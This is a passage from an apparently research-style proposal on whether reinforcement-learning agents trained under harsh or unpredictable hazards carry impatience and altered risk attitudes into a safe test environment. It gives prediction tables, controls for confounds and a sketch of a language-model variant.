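| 0.999 | 94 steps |
| 0.99 | 119 steps |
| 0.98 | 157 steps |
| 0.9405 | 371 steps |

If an agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 trained under a 5% hazard and still behaved as if the hazard existed, it should stay in the patch for about 371 steps instead of 119. By step 371, the patch would yield less than 3% of its original reward. The method is less useful for very patient agents, because discount factors of 0.999 and 1 give almost the same leaving time.

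### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would cross harshness with unpredictability during training, then compare all the agents in one safe environment. Each experiment should vary only one kind of harshness and one kind of unpredictability. A good first experiment would cross the average hazard (low or high) with its variability (fixed or changing between episodes), because the popular prediction for this case differs from the mathematical one.

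The table shows when an ideal agent with a γ of 0.99 would be indifferent between 4 points now and 10 points later. The varying hazards follow the exponential distribution used in Pathworld.

| Hazard in training | Indifference delay |
| --- | --- |
| 1% in every episode | 46 steps |
| 1% on average, varying | 50 steps |
| 5% in every episode | 15 steps |
| 5% on average, varying | 21 steps |

The agents with the high, varying hazard should be the least patient according to the popular reading of life-history theory, but according to the mathematics it should be those with the high, fixed hazard. In a safe test environment, an agent that adapts fully should have an indifference delay of 91 steps whatever its training, while an agent that fully keeps its training behaviour should have the delay in the table.

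**Training.** All groups should use the same network, γ and number of training steps. Each agent would have a hazard gauge that is blank in 90% of episodes. In the other 10%, the gauge would show the episode's true hazard, drawn from a wide range that includes zero, so that every agent learns to read it. Agents under a high hazard earn less, so the experimenter should multiply their rewards by a constant that gives all groups the same average return. Adding a constant to the rewards instead would change the incentive to end an episode.

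After training, the experimenter should freeze the networks and place all agents in the same safe environment, with layouts they haven't seen. The gauge would be blank in half the tests and show zero in the other half. A difference between agents that remains when the gauge shows zero would be real carry-over from training, while one that appears only when the gauge is blank would reflect missing information. The experimenter should also check whether the agents forecast the delayed reward correctly, to separate impatience from expected danger.

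To measure risk attitude, the experimenter would offer a choice between a coin flip for 0 or 10 points and guaranteed amounts from 1 to 9 points. Both options would deliver their points at the same time, so that patience doesn't affect the choice. Hazard alone shouldn't move the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount the agent values as much as the flip, from its risk-neutral value of 5. A second experiment should therefore test small and large survival budgets, each with steady and noisy rewards. Earlier results suggest the following predictions for each mechanism.

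| Mechanism in training | Indifference delay | Certainty equivalent of the coin flip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High hazard the agent can't change | Shorter | 5 |
| Uncertain hazard with the same average | Longer than with a known hazard | 5 |
| Time limit treated as a true ending | Shorter | 5 |
| All rewards smaller by the same factor | No change | 5 |
| Small budget with much future reward to lose | No clear prediction | Below 5 |
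| Small budget near the end, losses ignored beyond it | No clear prediction | Above 5 |
| Noisy rewards, learned by trial and error | Shorter if the designer tunes γ on scarce data | Below 5 |
| Volatile rewards that favour fast learning | No clear prediction | Below 5 |
| Short lifetimes in meta-training | Shorter | Below 5 if the agent must first learn the odds |
| Critic that penalises spread | No clear prediction | Below 5 |

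These predictions describe behaviour that fits the training conditions. The experiment would test whether that behaviour persists in the safe environment. The effects in the noise and volatility rows come from learning through trial and error, so the agents would need to learn the coin flip's payoffs from experience during the test.

Several other differences between the groups could produce a false result:

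- **Exploration.** Under a 5% hazard, only 0.6% of episodes reach step 100, so agents from that group may never have learned what distant rewards are worth. Starting some episodes close to those rewards would let all groups collect them equally often.
- **Competence.** Each agent should first pass a test with a single reward and no choice to make, so that poor navigation isn't mistaken for impatience.
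- **Tuning.** If the experimenter chooses the best γ for each group separately, the groups will differ in patience before the test begins.
- **Adaptive difficulty.** A generator that keeps the success rate near 50% would make the harsh environment easier and the mild one harder, and so remove the difference under study.
- **Chance.** Identical training can produce opposite habits, as it did in Lange and Sprekeler's networks, so each group needs dozens of networks.
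- **Unfamiliarity.** The safe environment differs more from harsh training than from mild training. Testing all groups in an unfamiliar dangerous environment as well would show whether agents simply do worse the further they are from home.

After testing the agents with their weights frozen, the experimenter could let them learn again and record how quickly the difference between the groups shrinks. If it disappeared within a few episodes, it would matter little for an agent that keeps learning, but it could still matter for one whose weights stay fixed after release.

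A version for language models could cut off answers at random during training. The cutoff rate would be either low or high, and either fixed or varied between tasks. Besides small lotteries, the test would then need choices unrelated to the training tasks, such as choosing between payments at different dates and giving advice on real dilemmas.
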